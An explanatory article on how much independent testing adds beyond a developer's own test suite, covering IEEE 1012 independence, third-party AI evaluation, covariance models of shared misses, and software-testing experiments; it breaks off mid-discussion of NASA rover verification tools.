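# How much independent testing adds beyond a developer's own test suite

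## What independent testing is and how its contribution can be measured

Independent testing is testing by people who did not build a system and do not answer to those who did. It usually follows the developer's own tests, which together make up the developer's suite. The system may be a program, a vehicle or an AI model, and the independent tester may be a separate test team, the customer, a government institute or an outside evaluator. Whether this second round is worth the time and money depends largely on how many defects it catches that the first round missed. That number varies widely, because some independent testers test things the developer did not, while others mostly repeat the developer's tests.

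### Levels of testing

Software engineers sort tests into levels by how much of the system they exercise. These levels are usually shown in the V-model. Design steps run down the left arm of the V, from the customer's requirements through the system specification and the architecture to the detailed design of each piece of code. Test steps run up the right arm, and each one checks the design step opposite. Unit tests check single pieces of code against the detailed design. Integration tests check whether the pieces work together as the architecture specifies. A system test checks the whole system against its specification, and an acceptance test, run by or for the customer, determines whether the customer accepts the system.

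Emergency braking in a truck can illustrate the four levels of testing. *Identifying Redundancies and Gaps Across Testing Levels During Verification of Automotive Software* (Bisht, Kindu Ejigu and colleagues, 2023) describes it in a case study at the truck maker Scania, whose own scheme has more than four steps and uses other names for them. A camera and a radar monitor the road. When the truck is about to hit something, a light and a sound warn the driver, and if the driver does nothing, the truck brakes. In a unit test, a programmer might feed the speed-checking code a series of readings and check the output. In integration testing, engineers connect the small computers behind the radar, the camera, the speedometer and the warning light, and check that each one can use the signals the others send. In the system test, the complete truck approaches an obstacle with all its other functions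 running. In acceptance testing, the haulage firm finds out whether the truck meets its needs, which may include some that nobody wrote down, such as that the truck shouldn't brake hard beside every parked car in a narrow street.

In theory, each level of testing finds faults that the level below cannot. Suppose the radar code reports distances in metres and the braking code reads them as feet. Both pass their unit tests because each does what its own design requires, and the fault appears only when someone joins them. Two functions that control the same brakes will conflict only in a complete vehicle. And if the specification is wrong, code that follows it will pass every test written from it, and only comparing the product with what the customer needs can expose the mistake.

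The same reasoning implies that test levels should not repeat each other. In the theory Bisht and colleagues describe, once a lower level has established that a function works, nobody should need to test it again at a higher level, where tests are harder to design and more expensive to run. *2.2 Test Levels and Test Types*, the certification body ASTQB's summary of a standard syllabus for software testers, distinguishes levels by attributes such as the object under test, the objectives and the typical defects, in order to avoid overlap. To make overlap countable, Bisht and colleagues call tests redundant when they invoke the same functionality with inputs from the same equivalence partition, a class of inputs that the software should treat alike. They define a gap as a requirement, or a prescribed partition, that no test covers. Scania's tests contained both redundancies and gaps.

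### Degrees of independence

Nothing in the V-model requires a new tester at each level. One team could run all four, so independence needs a definition of its own. The standard one comes from IEEE 1012, the verification and validation standard of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. In the edition that IEEE (2005) published, independent verification and validation (IV&V), in which a separate organisation checks a project's requirements, design, code and tests while the project runs, has three parts:

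- *Technical independence.* The checkers took no part in the development and form their own understanding of the problem and the solution. They use their own test tools, or first test any shared tool for errors that could hide errors in the software.
- *Managerial independence.* Responsibility lies with an organisation outside both development and programme management. It chooses what to test, how and when, and it can report its findings without the developer's approval.
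- *Financial independence.* The developer does not control the budget, and so cannot starve the checking of funds when a project runs late.

Newer editions have replaced that one, most recently IEEE (2025), but the three parts have lasted. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, written in the early 1990s about the Space Shuttle's software, includes them. *Guiding Principles of IV&V*, a Malaysian government handbook from Jabatan Digital Negara, takes them from the 2012 edition.

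Writers on AI evaluation mostly distinguish first-party, second-party and third-party evaluation instead. The developer conducts first-party evaluation, outsiders under contract to the developer conduct second-party evaluation, and outsiders independent of the developer conduct third-party evaluation. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common system of reporting AI flaws, uses this division. The table compares these categories with the five forms of checking that IEEE describes. The matches in the last column are approximate and are not part of the IEEE standard.

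| IEEE's form | Who does the checking | Technical | Managerial | Financial | Nearest AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous | Third-party evaluation |
| Modified | A firm that reports to the lead developer | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous | Second-party evaluation |
| Integrated | A separate organisation working beside the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous | Outside evaluators embedded at a developer |
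| Internal | Other staff of the developer | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | First-party evaluation by a separate team |
| Embedded | The developer's staff, in the same meetings and reviews | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | First-party evaluation inside the model team |

The word "embedded" in the table can be confusing because it has two meanings. IEEE uses it for checkers who are the developer's own people and the least independent of all, but the embedded evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit in September 2026 are outsiders with access close to an employee's.

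Independence has trade-offs. The Air Force told the National Academies' committee that the further its IV&V teams were from daily development, the longer their findings took to reach the developers. Internal checkers already know the system, but IEEE is concerned that they will overlook an error because they share the assumption or the tool that hid it from their colleagues.

The two vocabularies match least closely in the top row. Classical IV&V is done on behalf of a customer. Under NASA's *IVV 09-1* (2023), the technical framework of the agency's IV&V programme, analysts settle their rights to proprietary information in the project plan and then follow the work from concept documents to operation. Outside evaluators of AI models seldom have such rights and, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), depend on the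 goodwill of a few companies. So a third party may be formally fully independent and still see far less than an IV&V contractor does.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independent evaluators as those who are free to judge and publish without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computing power and model access, and who can run tests, repeat them and keep testing over time. Taking part in a testing exercise does not by itself meet this definition. In a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents, Kenya's AI Safety Institute built new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Adan and colleagues found no record that it ran a model itself.

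### Where AI models differ from other software

Unlike the truck, an AI model has at best a partial specification, since nobody can write down the right response to every possible request. NASA tells its analysts to ask three questions of any system: whether the software will do what it is supposed to do, whether it will avoid doing what it is not supposed to do, and whether it will respond as expected under adverse conditions. When a model answers free text from millions of people, analysts have no natural point at which to stop checking the second and third. The V-model's principle that a finished level need not be repeated is also much less reliable, because there is no complete list of requirements to check against.

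The definition of a defect is also less settled. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Because policies can be implicit, two competent people can read the same answer from a model and disagree about whether it breaks an unwritten policy. Their defect counts would then differ even where their observations agree.

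Finally, a model's behaviour varies from run to run. Suppose it does something harmful in 2% of runs on a certain prompt. A tester who runs the prompt *n* times sees the behaviour at least once with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 18% for ten runs and 87% for a hundred. If the developer and an outsider each run the same prompt ten times, there is a 15% chance that only the outsider sees the behaviour, even though the outsider added only ten more runs. Such a finding is real and useful, but it is poor evidence that the outsider's independence produced it, since the developer would probably have found the behaviour too with a hundred runs.

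### Checking a claim and looking for the unknown

People commission a second test to check whether a developer's claim is true or to find defects that nobody knows about. Repeating the developer's tests helps to check a claim, but it is mostly wasted effort when the aim is to find unknown defects.

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists three purposes for outside assessment. *Confirmation* means examining the developer's own evaluations. An assessor may re-run them, review whether they measure what they are meant to measure, or check the reasoning from the results to the conclusion that a model is safe to release. *Robustness* means testing the same safety claims by methods the assessor chooses, including deliberate attacks on the safeguards. *Supplementation* means providing the developer with expertise or extra staff, such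 as a biosecurity specialist who designs a test the company could not design alone.

Confirmation means checking the developer's claims. Assessors who replicate a test aim to use the same model, prompts and scoring rules as the developer, and the Forum suggests that they concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. An example is a developer's report that its model falls just short of a dangerous level of skill at autonomous AI research. Agreement between the two sets of results is useful, but small differences prove little because the model's outputs vary randomly. Replication can also reveal defects, mainly in the testing itself, such as coding errors, biased scoring or a result that depends on the exact wording of a prompt.

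Robustness work is closer to discovery, and here the Forum reverses its advice on repetition. It recommends giving attackers a list of known vulnerabilities so that they don't spend time finding them again, and it values open-ended assessment for exploring new areas instead of accidentally replicating known results. Robustness work is still not purely discovery, because the Forum frames it too as a test of the developer's claims. An assessor who tests only those claims may miss a danger that the developer did not think to make a claim about.

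Supplementation fits neither purpose neatly. It can find defects, but the specialist is in effect part of the developer's team. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) held that an organisation which provides services to a developer should not later audit it, and they pointed to IV&V as a model for keeping the roles separate. The Forum's report allows one engagement to combine several functions. The Forum's members are also the companies under assessment, and the report describes practices they use or are considering, so it is good evidence of what developers want from outsiders but provides no evidence of what outsiders find.

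### Four measures

Suppose a developer's test suite and an independent team test the same version of a program in parallel. The suite finds 80 defects and the team finds 30, 20 of which the suite also finds.

*Overlap* can refer to the tests or to the defects found. In the example, the two efforts had 20 of the 90 distinct defects in common, a defect overlap of 22%. That figure does not measure how similar the tests were. If every defect were like the earlier prompt that misfires in 2% of runs, two testers who each ran exactly the same tests ten times would share only about a tenth of the defects that either found. Defect overlap is even less informative when testing is sequential, because the developer has normally repaired what the suite found before the independent team starts. Repetition can then be detected only from the overlap in tests.

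*Added finds* are the defects that the independent testers found and the developer's suite missed, ten in this case. They show most directly what the second round contributes, provided that someone also records how serious they were. They are easy to confuse with what IEEE calls effectiveness, which is the number of anomalies the independent testers found divided by the number found by all sources. Effectiveness here would be 30 out of 90, or a third, but the developer already had 20 of those 30 defects.

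*Defects missed by both* matter most to users, but nobody can count them during testing. NASA's software handbook reports that problems in the Shuttle and the International Space Station came to light well into operations, despite the agency's best engineers, and that new tools and perspectives kept uncovering more. (NASA runs an IV&V programme, so it has an interest in making this point.) The number can be estimated if the suite and the team miss defects independently of each other. The suite caught 20 of the team's 30 defects. If those 30 are a fair sample, the suite's 80 defects are two thirds of the total, which is therefore 120, and both missed 30. But if some defects are hard for anyone to find, the sample is not fair and the true number missed is higher, possibly much higher.

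*Decisions changed* is the number of choices that came out differently because of the second test, such as postponing a release, adding a safeguard or refusing a contract. One finding that stops a dangerous release matters more than fifty cosmetic ones. This is also the only measure on which a pure replication can score well, since a confirmed result may settle whether a customer buys. It is hard to measure because it depends on what the developer would otherwise have done, which outsiders rarely know.

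All four measures may miss some of the benefit. The Air Force told the National Academies' committee that the mere presence of a capable IV&V team gives developers an incentive to work more carefully. This is the opinion of an organisation that pays for such teams, but it is plausible. If it is right, having good independent testers reduces the number of defects left for them to find.

For this reason, a late stage that finds few defects is hard to interpret. IEEE warns that a low effectiveness figure may reflect good development, weak checking or some of each. Suppose three trucks each go through an acceptance test that finds one defect. The first truck started with five defects, and the developer's suite caught the other four. The second started with a hundred, and the suite caught ninety-nine. The third also started with a hundred, but the suite caught sixty, the acceptance testers mostly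 reran the suite's tests, and thirty-nine defects remained when the truck went into use. The acceptance report looks the same in all three cases. The developer's defect records distinguish the first truck from the second. The problem with the third becomes apparent when drivers complain some months later, or sooner if somebody compares the acceptance tests with the developer's.

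## Probability models of why two test efforts miss the same defects

Suppose a developer's suite misses 40% of a program's defects and an outside tester, working alone, would also miss 40%. If the two sets of misses were unrelated, 16% of the defects would get past both. The real figure is likely to be higher, because a defect that one competent tester overlooks is often hard for the next one to find too. The mathematics of this effect comes from efforts to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program.

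### Separately written programs

In N-version programming, several teams write a program from one specification without communicating, the finished programs run side by side, and the system acts on the majority's output. If the programs failed independently, two that each fail once in a thousand uses would fail together once in a million. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that engineers should not expect independent failures even when the teams work in complete isolation.

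Their model starts from a function θ(x), the proportion of programmers who, given the job, would write a program that fails on input x. Two programmers picked separately and at random both fail on that input with probability θ(x)², so on any single input their failures are independent. But users supply many inputs, and some are harder than others. Averaged over inputs, the chance that both programs fail is

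mean(θ²) = mean(θ)² + variance(θ)

The first term on the right is the value independence would give. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins, tossed under one of two conditions chosen at random. Each coin shows tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under the other. Overall, each coin shows tails half the time, but both show tails with probability 0.26 rather than the 0.25 expected under independence. Seeing tails on the first coin is slight evidence that the 0.6 condition holds, which makes tails on the second more likely.

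The excess is small for the coins because 0.4 and 0.6 are close together. In software it can be much larger, because failures are concentrated on a few inputs. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example with five possible inputs, one of which makes up 99% of use and never causes a failure. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of uses, and two such programs fail together on 0.37%, about 110 times the rate expected if they failed independently. Knight and Leveson's experiment with human programmers had already found more joint failures than would be expected under independence.

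The result is an average over all pairs of programs that might have been written. The two programs in a particular pair may fail on entirely different inputs, but Eckhardt and Lee point out that one such pair does not refute the model, just as two heads in a row do not prove a coin biased.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, then let the teams use different methods, such as different programming languages. Each method has its own difficulty function, because what is hard to get right in one language may be easy in another. The variance in the formula becomes a covariance, which measures how far inputs that are hard under one method are also hard under the other. A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, so in theory programs written by suitably different methods could fail together less often than if their failures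 were independent.

### From programs to testers

*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applies the same algebra to two rounds of fault-finding on a single program. It replaces inputs with defects and programs with test efforts.

For each defect i, let aᵢ be the probability that the developer's suite misses it and bᵢ the probability that the outsider does. These are probabilities because the same people, with the same methods and budget, could have run many different sets of tests. Ten runs of the earlier prompt that misfires 2% of the time, for instance, have a miss probability of 0.82. The chance that both efforts miss a typical defect then follows in four steps:

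1. For a single defect, both efforts miss it with probability aᵢ × bᵢ, provided that neither influences the other.
2. Write each probability as its average over all defects plus a deviation: aᵢ = mean(a) + dᵢ and bᵢ = mean(b) + eᵢ. The deviation dᵢ is positive for defects that the developer is more likely than usual to miss.
3. Multiply out. The product is mean(a) × mean(b), plus mean(a) × eᵢ, plus mean(b) × dᵢ, plus dᵢ × eᵢ.
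4. Average over all defects. Deviations from an average themselves average zero, so the two middle terms vanish. The average of dᵢ × eᵢ remains, and that is the covariance of a and b.

The result is

mean(a × b) = mean(a) × mean(b) + cov(a, b)

If the outsider has the same miss probabilities as the developer, the covariance is simply the variance of a, as in Eckhardt and Lee's formula. The outsider's added finds, as a share of all defects, are what the developer missed less what both missed:

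added share = mean(a) × (1 − mean(b)) − cov(a, b)

### A worked example

In this example, a program has 1,000 defects, half of them easy for the developer to find and half hard. The developer's suite misses 10% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones, so it finds 600 and leaves 400. The table shows what each of five outside testers would add. The first three are equally good when they work alone.

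| Outsider | Misses among easy defects | Misses among hard defects | Would find alone | Covariance with developer | Added finds | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same profile as the developer | 10% | 70% | 600 | +0.09 | 150 | 250 |
| Misses unrelated to the developer's | 40% | 40% | 600 | 0 | 240 | 160 |
| Reversed profile | 70% | 10% | 600 | −0.09 | 330 | 70 |
| Stronger, similar profile | 4% | 50% | 730 | +0.069 | 223 | 177 |
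| Specialist in the hard defects | 100% | 20% | 400 | −0.12 | 280 | 120 |

The outsider with the same profile does poorly because most of the defects the developer missed are hard to find. Of the 400 that remain, 350 are hard and 50 are easy. The outsider would have missed 40% of the original 1,000 defects but misses 62.5% of these. Estimating the undiscovered defects from the overlap between the two testers' finds, as if their misses were independent, would give 50 when 250 remain.

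The last two rows show that an outsider's overall skill is a poor guide to how much the outsider will add, because only success on defects that the developer tends to miss counts. The specialist finds none of the easy defects and only 400 defects in total, compared with the stronger tester's 730. But the developer has already found most of the easy defects, so the specialist adds 57 more than the stronger tester does.

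Each repetition of the same kind of testing also finds fewer new defects than the last. A third tester with the developer's profile would add only 78 defects to the 750 that the first two had found, whereas one with the reversed profile would add 222, more than the second tester did. Littlewood and colleagues derive this law of diminishing returns for repeating any method whose success varies from defect to defect, as every method's does in practice.

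None of this depends on who employs the outsider, because organisational independence does not change which defects are hard to find. A separate firm with its own budget and the right to publish still belongs in the first row if it recruits people with the developer's background and gives them the developer's methods.

### Evidence from railway signalling

The five outsiders are hypothetical, but Littlewood and colleagues had data from an earlier laboratory study of railway signalling software. The experimenters recruited 88 computer science students, trained half to check code by reading it and half to test what the program did, and gave everyone the same two simulated signalling programs. Each program contained eight faults taken from fieldwork at signalling contractors. After exclusions, 27 checkers and 36 testers remained.

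Checkers and testers often missed different faults. In the second program, 15% of checkers and 94% of testers missed one fault, while 81% of checkers and 28% of testers missed another. Littlewood and colleagues used these miss rates to calculate the share of faults that would survive one or two rounds of work.

| Share of faults left | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 41.2% | 44.0% |
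| One tester | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| Two checkers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One checker and one tester | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if misses were independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

Testing was less effective than checking on both programs. But after one checker has examined Program 2, a second checker would find another 18.7% of the faults, while a tester would find another 26.1%. The covariance is negative in Program 2, so a checker and a tester together do better than they would if the two methods found faults independently. In Program 1 the covariance is slightly positive, but the mixed pair still does better than two checkers, by a smaller margin.

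The data cover only sixteen faults and come from student participants. Nobody ran a checker and a tester in sequence. The figures for pairs come from multiplying the two miss rates for each fault, which assumes the first step of the derivation holds. The data do show that the two methods had very different profiles on real signalling faults, and the advantage of mixing them follows from that.

Littlewood and colleagues also prove, more generally, that if using method A twice would be exactly as good as using method B twice, then using each once is better than using either twice, unless the two methods have identical profiles. With more than two methods and similar conditions, the best plan is to spread effort over them as evenly as possible. Without the equal-quality condition, a negative covariance guarantees only that the mixed pair beats the worse of the two repeated pairs.

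They give an example in which mixing two methods does worse than repeating one. Checkers missed 70% of the faults involving labels for train routes and 33% of the others, while testers missed 29% and 55%. In a hypothetical program with equal numbers of each kind of fault, two testers would miss 19.2% of the faults and a checker paired with a tester would miss 19.4%, even though the covariance between the two methods' miss rates is negative. That gap is too small to rely on, because averaging within each class of fault makes repetition look better than it is. In the pooled data for the original programs, averaging made two testers look six percentage points better than they were. Still, adding a different method can leave more faults than repeating the developer's own if the different method is sufficiently worse at finding faults in general.

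### Why misses correlate

Anything that makes the same defects hard for both parties raises the covariance. The most basic cause is the difficulty of the problem. Landing an aircraft in turbulent wind shear is harder to program correctly than level flight in calm air, so two teams with nothing in common would both be more likely to get it wrong. But difficulty often depends on the method used. In the railway fieldwork, engineers made mistakes with the route labels both when they wrote them and when they independently checked labels other engineers had written. The student testers, who watched the program's behaviour, caught most of the faults in those labels.

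A shared specification has a stronger effect. If it prescribes the wrong behaviour and both parties take their expected results from it, both will miss the defect however carefully they work, so a and b are both 1. An ambiguous specification can do the same when most readers resolve the ambiguity in the same wrong way. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, found signs of this in programs written by AI. They gave Knight and Leveson's specification to several AI coding agents built on a range of models, then ran the 48 programs that passed an initial screen on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. They traced many of these joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

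Shared training may also have contributed. Ron and colleagues note that their models learned from overlapping text and that some were closely related, much as the students in the original experiment had taken similar courses. Since every program came from the same specification, the experiment cannot separate the specification's influence from that of training. It does show that combining programs can help even when their failures are correlated. Single programs failed on 387 inputs on average, and groups of three that took a majority vote failed on 131.

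Shared tools can hide defects from both the developer and the independent tester as completely as a wrong specification can. If a simulator never produces a certain sensor fault, nobody who relies on it will see how the software responds to that fault. Technical independence, as IEEE 1012 describes it, addresses this cause directly. Managerial and financial independence address none of the four causes, except where they leave the independent tester free to choose a different method.

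### What the models assume

The first step of the derivation assumed that, for any given defect, one party's success or failure does not affect the other's. This assumption fails when the outsider reruns the developer's tests, because a conventional program normally gives the same result on the same input, so the rerun adds nothing. The 150 finds in the example, for an outsider with the developer's profile, therefore depend on the outsider writing new tests, even if they are of the same kind. The assumption also fails when a tester reads the developer's test list in order to avoid repeating it, but that tester should do better than the formula predicts.

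Teams can also influence each other indirectly. In one case mentioned in the review by Littlewood and colleagues, a team finds a mistake in the shared specification and the project's managers send the correction to every team. *When does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?* (Salako and Strigini, 2013) extends the models to developments linked in ways like this.

The model also assumes that the set of defects stays fixed. In practice, the developer repairs what the suite finds before the outsider begins, and a repair can introduce a new defect that was not there when the suite ran. The outsider may then add more than the model predicts, but the extra defects found are not evidence of how well the two profiles complement each other. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* considers another complication in systems made of several program versions, where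 debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions more alike.

The answer depends most on the assumption that every defect counts equally. Users meet some defects daily and others almost never. In a study of large IBM systems, cited in the review by Littlewood and colleagues, a third of the faults uncovered each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years. Littlewood and colleagues show that the covariance formula still holds if each defect is weighted by the share of failures it causes, but the weighting may change the ranking of outsiders. Suppose that in the worked example the easy defects cause 90% of all failures. After the defects found by the developer and the outsider are fixed, the outsider with the reversed profile leaves 7% of the original failure rate. The outsider with the developer's own profile leaves 5.8%, despite finding fewer than half as many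 additional defects, because it catches nearly all the easy defects the developer missed. If the weights instead reflect harm, and the hard defects include the few that could kill someone, the reversed profile is far better.

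## Controlled experiments with separate testers and different methods

The covariance formula shows that the benefit of outside testing depends heavily on whether the outsider has trouble finding the same defects as the developer, but it cannot predict which outsiders will. An outsider may use the developer's methods or different ones. Hiring a separate organisation often changes the people, the methods and the amount of labour all at once. Since the 1980s, experimenters have tried to vary these factors one at a time, mostly with students or small groups of professionals.

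### One project with IV&V and one without

The experiments closest to the practical question took place at Virginia Tech in the 1990s. Two groups built a software system from the same requirements, but only one had an independent verification and validation (IV&V) team. In each phase of development, the experimenters recorded which faults each group found and how long it took to remove them. Arthur, Gupta and colleagues (1996), in *Reducing the Mean Time to Remove Faults Through Early Fault Detection*, reported that the group with IV&V detected errors earlier and removed them in substantially less time on average. *Adding Value to the Software Development Process* (1998), an account of the work funded by NASA's Langley Research Center, also reported a test of the finished systems, in which the IV&V group's system was substantially more robust.

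Arthur and Nance (2000), in *Verification and Validation Without Independence*, reported that the IV&V group detected errors a full phase of development earlier and removed them with half the effort. The group also produced better documentation, apparently because its checkers kept pressing the developers to resolve the anomalies the checkers had noted. Arthur and Nance were arguing for IV&V, and Arthur had helped run the experiments, but the mechanism they describe is plausible. A checker who reads the requirements before anyone writes code can catch an ambiguous sentence before programmers build several modules on one reading of it, when the repair would be much larger.

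Each condition contained only one project, so even if IV&V had no effect, the group that had it would come out ahead on a given measure about half the time. With three projects in each condition, the chance that all three IV&V projects would beat all three others by luck is 1 in 20, and with five in each it is 1 in 252. Doing well on several measures adds little evidence, since a group of stronger programmers would probably find faults earlier, remove them faster and deliver a more robust system.

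The 1998 report's test of statistical significance can show that the faults in one project had different histories from those in the other, but not why, because all the faults in a project came from the same few people. Early detection is also partly built into IV&V, which puts people to work on the early documents. The experiments provide less evidence about the additional faults that independent testing finds. The robustness test provides the most, but it too compares only two systems.

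*A practical experience with independent verification and validation* found no benefit on two NASA flight dynamics projects, but Zelkowitz and Rus (2004) judged the Space Shuttle's IV&V successful.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

An experiment on coincident failures that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986 can help judge how much two groups differ when neither has an IV&V team. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, they had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program for a simple missile-defence problem, which was to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each version first had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million further inputs.

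Six versions never failed, and the worst failed 9,656 times, a failure rate below 1%. Even the worst program was fairly reliable, but the range is a reason for caution about the Virginia Tech result, because two teams with the same specification can produce very different software for reasons unrelated to who checked it.

The main finding was that at least two versions failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on fewer than 130. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of Faults in an N-Version Software Experiment*, later traced the failures to faults in the code. Some programmers had made equivalent logical mistakes. Others had made apparently unrelated mistakes, in different parts of the solution, that caused failures on the same difficult inputs. The researchers doubted that small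 changes in working conditions, such as giving each team a different programming language, would have made much difference.

Supporters of N-version programming objected that the programmers were students and that the development process was less disciplined than an industrial one. Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described their work inaccurately. They had originally concluded only that the assumption of independent failures did not hold for the problem they studied. It doesn't follow that voting among several versions is useless.

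The objection about students persists. In *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Jones (2026) compared it to the complaint that psychologists generalise from American undergraduates. The objection is a fair reason to distrust the exact size of the excess, but a weaker reason to expect professionals to fail independently, since they also find awkward inputs difficult.

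The experiment is only an analogy for independent testing, because the participants wrote programs rather than looking for defects in someone else's. Its relevant finding is that separation alone did little to keep programmers from making mistakes in the same places, even though some worked on opposite sides of the continent.

### A second team with the same method

*An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) reports the most realistic test of what additional people contribute. The participants were professional developers at Lucent Technologies who were building a compiler for a telephone switching system. In a code inspection, reviewers read new code separately, meet to collect the defects they have found, and send them to the author for repair. Over 18 months, the experimenters randomly varied how 88 inspections were set up. Each team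 had one, two or four reviewers, and either one or two teams inspected each piece of code. When there were two teams, the code's author either had to repair the defects the first team found before the second team began, or was not allowed to.

None of this had a significant effect on how many defects the inspections found. Some combinations greatly lengthened the time from finished code to finished repairs, which matters on a live project.

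Porter and colleagues had hoped to estimate the number of undiscovered defects from the overlap between reviewers, the method described earlier for a developer's suite and an independent team. They gave up partly because reviewers often found sets of defects that did not overlap at all. If reviewers share so little, a second team ought to add something, even though the evidence above looks like good evidence that it mostly repeats the first team's work.

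The most likely explanation is noise. Nobody knew how many defects each piece of code contained, so the experimenters compared inspections by defects found per thousand lines, which assumes that defects were about equally common throughout the code. The original plan also gave each of the two-team arrangements only a ninth of the inspections, or about ten. A moderate improvement could easily go unnoticed under those conditions. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) went back to the unexplained variation in *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections*. They found that the number of defects found depended much more on the code's author, the reviewers and the code itself than on the number or size of teams. They concluded that giving reviewers better techniques for detecting defects would improve inspections more than rearranging the teams would.

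The extra reviewers at Lucent were also very similar to the original ones. All eleven reviewers in the regular pool had been with the organisation for at least five years, had similar backgrounds and had received inspection training. The experiment deliberately did not change how they looked for defects. It therefore provides some evidence about the effect of adding colleagues, but little about the effect of adding outsiders.

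### A different method

Basili and Selby (1987), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, had 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students look for faults in small programs using three methods. In *code reading*, they worked out from the code what it did and compared that with the specification. In *functional testing*, they derived tests from the specification, and in *structural testing*, they chose tests that would execute every statement in the code. Among the professionals, code readers found the most faults. The ranking was less clear among the students, and later replications did not settle it. Code readers found more of the faults in the interfaces between parts of a program, and functional testers found more of the faults in its control flow.

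Selby (1986), in *Combining Software Testing Strategies*, used the professionals' results to work out what pairs of people would have found. One person found about half the faults on average, and a pair found about two thirds. Pairs would have missed only about a quarter of the faults if their misses had been unrelated, but they missed about a third, which shows the positive covariance from the earlier models in real data. The best pairs were two code readers, or a code reader and a functional tester. So a second person using the same method could do as well as one using a different method, if the method was good. The railway signalling data had suggested the same qualification.

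Other experimenters then tested whether methods find the faults they should find in theory. Apa, Dieste and colleagues (2013), in *Effectiveness for detecting faults within and outside the scope of testing techniques*, repeated a Madrid experiment with 23 master's students in Ecuador. Each student used equivalence partitioning and branch testing, in different sessions and on different programs. Equivalence partitioning takes tests from each class of inputs that the specification treats alike. In branch testing, a tester reads the code and makes every decision in it go both ways. In theory, branch testing would miss a part of the specification that the programmer forgot to implement, because the code has no branch for it. Equivalence partitioning would miss a function that the programmer added without being asked, because the specification doesn't mention it.

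The experimenters seeded each program with six faults, three within the scope of each method but outside the scope of the other. The students designed their tests on paper before they received a program they could run, so that they couldn't find faults just by experimenting with it.

Equivalence partitioning was more effective than branch testing on faults within scope, and branch testing was more effective on faults outside scope. As the table shows, the two methods had different faults in scope, so these results don't establish that partitioning is more precise or that branch testing is broader.

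| Method | Faults within the scope of partitioning | Faults within the scope of branch testing |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence partitioning | In scope: the higher in-scope rate | Out of scope: the lower out-of-scope rate |
| Branch testing | Out of scope: the higher out-of-scope rate | In scope: the lower in-scope rate |

The higher rate is in the middle column both times, but this could be because the faults in that column were easier for anybody to find. The experiment does show that testers find faults that their method gives them no reason to find, because people designing tests also read, wonder and notice things. Two testers with supposedly complementary methods will therefore find more of the same faults than the theory of the methods predicts.

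Perspective-based reading gives reviewers different tasks so that they don't all read a requirements document the same way. One reviewer reads as a tester and designs tests from the document, another reads as a developer and sketches a design, and another reads as a user and writes a manual. Each task makes the reviewer ask different questions. The tester, for instance, has to ask whether two requirements call for contradictory results from the same test.

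Basili, Green and colleagues, in *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, tried this with professional developers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. The documents included a 17-page specification for a cash machine, with 29 seeded defects, and a 16-page one for a parking garage, with 27. Everyone first reviewed documents in their usual way, then trained in one of the three roles and reviewed different documents. Because professionals' time was expensive, the experimenters simulated teams by pooling the defects found by people who had worked alone, one from each role. These teams covered the documents significantly better than simulated teams using the usual technique.

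This comparison keeps the number of people constant and changes what they do; Porter and colleagues did the reverse at Lucent. Together, the two experiments suggest that new methods help more than new people. I would find this more convincing if the roles had not always come second, when everyone had already had some practice. The training may also have made each reader better, with the differences between the roles contributing little. Basili and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which readers with a specific class of defect to look for did about 35% better than readers with a checklist or no system, and were no worse at finding other defects. Comparing mixed teams with teams of three trained readers who all took the tester's role would separate the two explanations.

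The case for a new method is clearest where the old one works poorly. In *Experimental Evaluation of Verification and Validation Tools on Martian Rover Software*, Brat, Giannakopoulou and colleagues simulated four independent teams debugging three successive versions of the program that controls an experimental NASA rover. One team used ordinary testing and the others used three kinds of analysis tool. The rover's program consists of many threads, which run at the same time and exchange information. Two threads can each end up waiting for the other, which stops the rover in the middle of its plan. This might happen only when events occur in one unusual order, and an ordinary test shows only what happens in the order that occurs during that run. One of the tools, a *model checker*, systematically explores the possible orders, and another can detect from a single successful run that a different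 order could have caused trouble.

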